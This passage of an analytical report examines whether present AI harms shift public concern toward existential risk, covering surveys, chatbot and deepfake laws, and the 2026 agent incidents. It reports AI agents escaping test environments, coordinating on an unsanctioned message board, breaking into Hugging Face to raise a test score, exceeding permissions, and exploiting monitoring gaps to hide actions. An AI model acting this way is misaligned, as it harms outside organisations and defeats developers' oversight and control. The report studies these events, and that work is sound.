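*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a separate survey, provides better support. It combined eight concerns about AI, including the threat to a person's own job, into a scale with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, and for eight questions this value implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questions.

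These correlations can't show that one worry causes another. Distrust of technology companies may lead someone to worry about both job losses and superintelligence. Some people also choose high numbers on every question, and Clearer Thinking asked only about AI, so its results can't separate people who fear AI in particular from people who fear most things. Worry about superintelligence might also cause worry about jobs, since people who already expect superintelligence might infer that it will take theirs.

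Worries can also go together while differing in strength. Among the 16 dangers in Clearer Thinking's study, misinformation ranked first for concern, job loss fourth and superintelligence 13th. About half the participants read longer descriptions of each danger, often with real cases, such as scammers who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher than the other participants', a difference that could be due to chance. Because they read longer descriptions of all 16 dangers, the test can't show whether reading about scams makes people more worried about superintelligence.

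Other research suggests that people sort AI risks into groups. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters and AI experts about 18 scenarios. Voters who expected AI cyberattacks to do great damage also tended to expect great damage from economic shocks such as a financial meltdown. Among experts, ratings of catastrophic risks correlated with ratings of authoritarianism and conflict between great powers. If voters still think this way, an AI agent that breaks into a company may make them worry about their savings before they worry about extinction. The Zurich experiments also found separate clusters for existential and present harms.

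In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The first option covers existential risks as well as present harms, since it would include a terrorist making a pathogen with AI. But the two fears call for different remedies. Someone who fears misuse may want checks on who can use a powerful model, while someone who fears the agents themselves has reason to want companies not to build them.

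Experts don't agree on which danger matters most either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%.

### When one worry grows quickly

Opposition to data centres rose so fast in 2026 that it offers a better test of whether these concerns are linked than a single survey does. If people have one overall concern about AI, their other worries about it should have risen too.

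The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively stayed at 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the spring sample was about as large as the summer one, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. The results are therefore evidence against a large spillover from opposition to data centres into broader concern about AI, but they can't rule out a small one.

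In the same survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed local data centres about equally. If a general dislike of AI explained most of the opposition, heavy users should have been noticeably less opposed.

People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centres. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons in March 2026, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI was not an option. A New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September recorded a wider range of reasons. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% gave water or the environment as their main worry about data centres and 18% gave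 a general distrust or dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo similarly called opposition to data centres and fear of extinction "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

Still, some environmental concern may come from hostility to AI, because people who dislike AI for other reasons may be quicker to notice its use of water and electricity. In July 2026, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Only about 3 in 10 were as concerned about meat production or air travel (Boston 25 News, *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

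The evidence on jobs is more mixed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved, from 51% to 52%. Answers differed widely by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
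|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Age groups whose pessimism about jobs grew more also had larger increases in general concern. The correlation is about 0.98, but four age groups are too few to establish a pattern. Labow reports that the share of young adults who were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose, from 38% to 60% in one year. Any of these worries could have led to the others, or young people could have heard about all of them from the same sources. Pew surveys members of a standing panel, so it could check whether the same people who came to expect job losses later became more concerned about AI.

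People can also be more concerned than excited about AI without coming close to believing that it poses an existential risk. Concern about extinction rose in YouGov's polls while pessimism about jobs was growing, but most of that increase came before the summer of 2025. Nobody has shown that the same people changed their minds about both.

### How three harms became laws

Laws are another way to test this, because legislators have to decide what a harm means before they write a remedy. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death. That October, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which a state senator had introduced in January. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots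 to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind children at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

The GUARD Act, proposed in Congress, would go further. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable if the companions they offered to minors encouraged self-harm, according to Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI* (2025). A company could obey both measures and still build a system it couldn't control.

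Katie Britt, a Republican senator who co-sponsors the GUARD Act, argued that companies able to make such brilliant machines could also put up proper guardrails. She assumes that the companies can control their products but have neglected to do so. People who worry about existential risk from AI argue that companies may be unable to control it, however hard they try. So someone angry about chatbots can end up overestimating how much control AI companies have over their systems.

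The response to sexual deepfakes was also narrow. In October 2023 a student in Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls at his school, and one of the girls campaigned for a federal law. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes publishing such images a crime and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexual images of real people. Travis M. notes that several countries opened investigations.

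The European Union then amended its AI rules to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, less than seven months after the height of the Grok affair, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also postponed duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire, until December 2027 or August 2028. The European Commission had proposed this delay in November 2025, so the ban did not cause it. But the episode shows that legislators can act firmly on one visible harm while giving companies more time to comply with wider rules.

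Job loss has no single event comparable to a death or a fake picture. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* cites a 2025 estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could replace more than 11% of American jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Yet only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete.

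In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped Californian employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone, but in 2026 the state adopted a law that protects workers from firing decisions made by AI alone. The law doesn't stop a human manager from replacing a whole department with AI, so it doesn't address most of the job losses that people fear. It doesn't address any risk of catastrophe either.

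A narrow law can remove much of the harm from deepfakes and chatbots. But slowing the development of more capable AI is one of the few ways to prevent mass unemployment, and it would also give people more time to reduce existential risk. In December 2025 Bowden described Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, as making that connection when he asked what people would do without work and called for a pause.

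### A coalition with different fears

Some campaigners think it doesn't matter whether each complaint leads people to believe in existential risk. If parents, workers and opponents of data centres all dislike the AI industry, they can support the same limits for different reasons, and those limits may reduce existential risk anyway. On this view, the limits could be adopted before most people believe in existential risk.

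The most prominent attempt to build such a coalition was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised it after publishing 33 principles in March for what it calls a pro-human movement. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes an audience of nearly 300, including religious leaders, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders told them that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He promised a bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, to permanently ban developing superintelligence.

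Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers", according to WKAR. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), however, report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that he and Sanders both warned of potentially catastrophic risks. Both also attacked the power of AI billionaires. In a December 2025 article for The Blaze, *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative policy writer shares Sanders' fears about job losses and unaccountable technology companies but, as a believer in limited government, is reluctant to call for new regulation.

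The speakers disagreed most on the measures most important for existential risk. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Doing both would be hard because China would have little reason to agree to a pause with a country that was trying to isolate it. Sanders also wanted Congress to act, but Bannon preferred executive action by Trump, who the day before had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

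The assembly is also weak evidence that present harms alone lead people to worry about existential risk. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning on extinction years before it shared a platform with bereaved parents, so people who already believed in the risk brought the other groups in. That fits Birkland's view that organised groups decide what an event comes to mean. Sanders's concern about jobs may have led him to worry about existential risk, since he stressed employment in December and loss of control in September. But he could have held both concerns all along, with the warnings from AI companies giving him a new reason to stress loss of control.

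The opposing view is that narrow remedies use up political attention. WKAR reports that the House of Representatives planned to vote as early as the day of the assembly on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Speaker Mike Johnson had just ruled out a moratorium on AI because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. A member of Congress could vote for the electricity bill and tell angry constituents that Congress had acted on AI. This is a political version of the distraction hypothesis, in which present harms draw attention away from existential risk.

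Narrow laws do not seem to have satisfied the public. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, even though Trump signed the deepfake law and Newsom signed the chatbot law in between. Perhaps few people had heard of the new laws, but voters who want more regulation are still concerned about AI.

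The evidence that politicians pass narrow AI laws in place of broad ones is mixed. In 2024 Newsom signed deepfake bills and vetoed SB 1047, which fits that idea. But in 2025 he signed a law on frontier AI developers two weeks before he signed the chatbot law, so a government can pass both kinds. The Take It Down Act had little to displace, because no bill on catastrophic AI risk was close to passing when Congress passed it.

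These three cases also give little support to the coalition argument. Hostility to AI was widespread while legislators were writing the laws, yet each law addressed little beyond the harm that prompted it, and the law on firing covered only a small part of that harm. The superintelligence ban would be an exception, but Sanders and Casar had only promised to introduce it.

Data centres may offer the coalition a better chance, because companies need them to train larger models. Voters who want to protect a river could slow AI development without having a view on extinction. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the governor of Texas, a Republican, imposed a statewide moratorium in August. New York had also paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

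However, Labow reports that most Americans also support making data centres use clean energy and pay for grid upgrades. Those measures would address many of the complaints but still let companies build as many data centres as they could afford. Companies can also move a project to another state or country, which would spare the original neighbours the noise and water use but would not reduce existential risk.

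## How companies and governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real organisations, and the companies that built them admitted it. These incidents came closer than any earlier event to testing the prediction that visible harm will make people take existential risk seriously. The harm resembled the loss of control that people fear, AI had clearly caused it, and companies and governments had several months to respond before the end of the year.

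In February, before the incidents, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's founders worry about existential risk, but the company had become less willing to fall behind its rivals to reduce that risk.

### Incidents that drew little response

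Hackers had already used AI agents to do serious damage. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several cases that could have alarmed people but mostly didn't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to do 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also dealt with quantum and cloud computing.

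The worst case was in Mexico, where one or more hackers used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. They stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. During a break-in at a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target and worked out a way to reach them, although the attackers had not set out to target those systems.

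In April Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos, had escaped from a test environment. A researcher had asked an early version to try to escape and send a message if it succeeded. It did so, but then gained broad internet access that nobody had asked for, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Anthropic described the escape deep inside a 244-page document, and few people outside the field paid attention.

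The thefts in Mexico did far more damage than the later attack on Hugging Face in July, yet politicians responded to them much less. That counts against the idea that people respond in proportion to visible harm. One possible reason is that humans directed the thefts, which made them weaker evidence that AI could escape human control. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests another reason. AI companies themselves told the public that the Hugging Face attack mattered, whereas little-known security firms supplied most of the details about Mexico. Two cases are too few to show which reason is right, and American politicians may also have cared more about the Hugging Face attack because it involved American companies.

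### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems. It had already reported the attack to the police. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get a better score on it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no OpenAI employee knew about the attack for several days.

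The attack looked worse after it was investigated. In late August an independent report found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own technical report dated the start of the behaviour to May and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests.

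Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees complained to senior executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. The New York Times first reported this in late September, and Marcus (2026) discusses it in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

Experts disagreed about what the attack meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the phrase "loss of human control". In her view, the models had a faulty reward function and were doing a task OpenAI had given them with tools OpenAI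 had provided. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, was somewhat reassured that the models had not set their own goal and were only trying to cheat on a test. He also thought OpenAI's first account read like marketing.

Khlaaf's description is compatible with the argument for existential risk, in which even a slightly wrong goal is dangerous. But the attack is only weak evidence that a more capable system would try to take lasting control, because these agents were pursuing a test score.

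The July disclosure led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic checked its records and found three incidents in which its models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August. On the evidence then available, these incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models had discovered and used a previously unknown flaw.

### The first month

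No law had required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. California's SB 53, the law on frontier developers that Newsom signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. But according to Booth, this applies only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds exclude many smaller incidents that might warn of a catastrophe. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final version.

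Some American politicians responded within days. Representative Greg Casar called the attack "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory safety tests and disclosure. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut down their systems. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. The attorneys general accused OpenAI of acting without "reasonable controls or oversight", a complaint about negligence that a person could make without believing that AI threatens humanity.

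The British government's AI Security Institute began examining how the models had behaved, according to Fakti.bg's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*. The government also advised other organisations to improve their cybersecurity. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, similarly warned companies that he expected attacks like this one to become common and thought most firms had not noticed that "the game has changed".

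Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The companies made the first costly changes. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The company said, in a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

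According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI reported significant expense and delays to its research, and estimated that new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity that had triggered it.

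Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These interruptions were short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

### Warnings from inside the companies

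In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, backed him and put the risk at more than 10%. Politicians reacted to Coxon faster than they had to the attack. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of members of Congress promoting new proposals that week. A Republican wanted a special session on AI, and a Democratic senator wanted urgent talks with China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the committee that handles most AI legislation, said, "This is scary stuff." Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

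On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down.

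One week before the House of Representatives was due to break for the election campaign, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the break until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). The request failed, but it suggests that they saw the safeguards as a priority, because staying in Washington would have left members less time to campaign. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

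### Late September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company used part of the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network security and improved its monitoring before it resumed training.

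Fixing the flaws that agents found doesn't show that the agents will stop looking for more. OpenAI had blamed the July attack on alignment as well as security, but the repairs it described in October were mostly to security. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

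Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stick to what it had permission to do. This probably cost more than an 11-day pause, since OpenAI had presumably expected customers to pay for the model. OpenAI was responding to behaviour it saw in its own tests, before the model could harm anyone outside the company.

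Governments acted mainly through talks and voluntary promises. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Two days later, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called an AI dialogue. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

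An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed the next day that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Unlike the accord, the investigation could lead to penalties. But Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

### The case against slowing down

Republican leaders mostly opposed new limits. According to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and could do it themselves. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests otherwise, because the company had decided that it couldn't risk pausing when rivals were close behind. Johnson's worry about China is a stronger argument, because if China kept going while American companies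 stopped, the world might face the same danger from Chinese systems a little later. An agreement that both countries could verify would answer this objection, but a dialogue falls far short of such an agreement.

Trump called the danger a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He found the executives' calls for rules suspicious, but frightened executives would also make such calls, as would executives who expected any rules to be mild. Trump did not oppose every precaution, and had earlier said that he favoured kill switches.

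Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. On this view, companies can deal with dangerous models one at a time. The July attack counts against that argument because OpenAI was still testing one of the models involved, so delaying its release would not have prevented the harm.

Other companies argued that the attack was a reason to spread AI more widely. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others signed an open letter against banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia then formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defence. OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. The attack gave the companies' argument some support, because Hugging Face had used its own AI to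 detect and analyse it, and Marcus notes that Chinese open-weight models helped Hugging Face respond.

Perrigo explains why safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion. Many people think open-weight models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones, and users can sometimes remove the open models' safeguards. If that is right, anyone might soon be able to run an agent as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Better defences would help against criminals with such agents, but they would not give a developer's own systems the goals the developer intends.

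### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The question did not separate AI from data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres by Crowell & Moring's count, or about 33 out of roughly 45 according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Landes attributes these votes mainly to local concerns.

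Some of the winners do want to restrict advanced AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, has proposed banning superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, called for a pause in AI development, though his campaign was mainly about a local data centre. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also won a House seat. They don't take office until January 2027, and Trump could still veto what they pass.

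Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal agency could review it. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include gaining unauthorised access to secure systems, which OpenAI's agents had already done, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. After the election, the bill was still in committee in both houses.

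The FRONTIER Act is less demanding and has more support from both parties. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with five co-sponsors, and it had 11 by mid-November. Crowell & Moring dates its introduction to June and WLRN to July, so the attack may not have prompted it.

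Congress moved faster on data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might also restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrived. A government might use such restrictions to slow China down because it fears superintelligence, or simply because it wants to win the AI race.

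### What each response cost

What people said in September was good evidence that they believed in the risk and worried about it. Calls for Congress to hold a special session or delay its recess were signs that those making them considered the issue a priority, though Congress did neither. Almost all the actions that required sacrifice came from AI companies, which could reverse them at any time.

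| Response | What it cost | Binding? | The danger it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, delays to research, more computing for monitoring | No | Unauthorised actions and dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training its most capable models | No | Agents escaping from research environments |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales from an October release | No | A model exceeding its permissions |
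| White House accord | Some outside scrutiny | No | Superintelligence, in its title |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would let the government order a shutdown | Only if passed | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Would let the government suspend a company's work | Only if passed | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would stop the largest training runs for a time and superintelligence for good | Only if passed | Superintelligence, including systems that resist shutdown |

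The most demanding measures explicitly mentioned existential risk, but none had become law. The measures that took effect were voluntary and mostly addressed dangers that companies had already seen. Like an airline that grounds its planes after a crash, a company that stops training to fix its test environment is taking the incident seriously, but it would have good reason to do so even if it thought extinction was impossible.

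Still, OpenAI went further than repairs required. In August it held back its largest run to gather "more evidence of alignment", which reflects a concern about the models' goals. Both companies had become more willing to accept delays since Anthropic's retreat in February, but neither had adopted a rule that would require it to accept one next time.

### Which causes fit best

The August pause could have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which came before it, or to OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the most dangerous level in OpenAI's safety framework. If the pause had a 90% chance of happening if companies respond to incidents, and a 60% chance if they respond only to capability, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The pause is therefore only weak evidence that companies respond to incidents.

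The September pause is better evidence for the influence of incidents, since it began when a model got onto the internet and no new finding about capability explains the date. If the pause had only a 10% chance under the second explanation, the ratio is 9, though these figures are guesses. The incident was far smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI may have reacted so strongly because it had learned in July what could happen next.

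Governments can also respond to an AI system's capabilities before it causes any harm. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds and lifted the order a few weeks later, according to a BBC report relayed by Fakti.bg. Business Standard instead reports that officials considered limiting foreign access but decided against it after Anthropic added safeguards. In both accounts, officials were worried about what the models could do, and the attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet.

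Legal and commercial motives probably explain some of what OpenAI did. By the time it announced the August pause, it had heard from a House subcommittee and 15 attorneys general, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. Before the attack, the same concern for business had led executives to put the release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings. A visible harm can therefore make caution more profitable without changing what anyone believes about extinction. This explanation fits Amodei's essay less well, because the essay called for restraint across the industry when a promise of better security would have cost less.

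Insiders' warnings best fit the timing of Congress's response. Members had known about the attack since July, but most of the new proposals came in the week of Coxon's resignation. The attack still mattered, since the AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his essay. But Sanders had wanted a pause since 2025, so the attack may have given him an opportunity without changing his mind.

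It is unclear how much the attack alarmed the insiders. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Insiders who already knew about those incidents would have learned less from the attack than the public did, and may have spoken out in September partly because people were finally willing to listen.

### The attack as a warning shot

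OpenAI itself called the attack a warning shot to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*. The attack gets more mixed grades on the eight conditions that researchers proposed for an effective warning. The grades in the table are judgements, as the researchers' own were.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Early enough | Partly met | People still had time to respond, but Congress had passed nothing four months later |
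| Visceral | Mostly not met | Nobody was hurt, and most people's lives went on as before |
| Sudden | Met | The attack took place over a weekend and OpenAI announced its role in one day |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised politicians far more than developers |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI identified its own models |
| Backlash against AI development | Partly met | Some politicians proposed bans, while companies promoted more AI for defence |
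| Policy response available | Partly met | Bills existed, but the president and the Speaker opposed strong limits |

The event gets its lowest grade for how visceral it was, though reactions in the August focus groups suggest that a vivid account can partly make up for that.

Surprise is harder to judge because it depends on the audience. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this. If so, the incident shouldn't have changed their estimate of existential risk by much, though it could still have made it harder for them to put off dealing with a known danger. Politicians had less reason to be surprised than they seemed to think, since Anthropic had published its account of the Mythos escape in April.

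People could also blame AI for the attack without blaming AI development. The attorneys general blamed OpenAI's carelessness, Wolf told companies to improve their defences, and Nvidia's alliance offered to build the tools. Several of the bills that followed take a similar approach. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on how organisations track and control their agents. Another bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers. These two bills might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they wouldn't limit the capabilities of the systems companies can build.

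## Whether attitudes and rules can change before transformative AI arrives

By early December 2026, Congress had three bills before it that would let the government block dangerous AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast their models improve. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Whether that is soon enough depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ by more than twenty years.

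### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an automated coder was as likely as not to arrive by mid-2028, and Eli Lifland thought the same for mid-2030.

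In November the group gave earlier dates for harder milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

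OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), though this is a target rather than a forecast.

In July 2026, the combined forecast of many people on the website Metaculus was that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and a stricter kind of general AI in October 2032. Weakly general AI has to pass several tests with one system, including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The stricter kind also has to assemble a complicated model car, which requires robotics.

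The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 for AGI if they do. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

| Milestone | Forecast or target | Longest delay for rules begun in July 2026 |
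|---|---|---|
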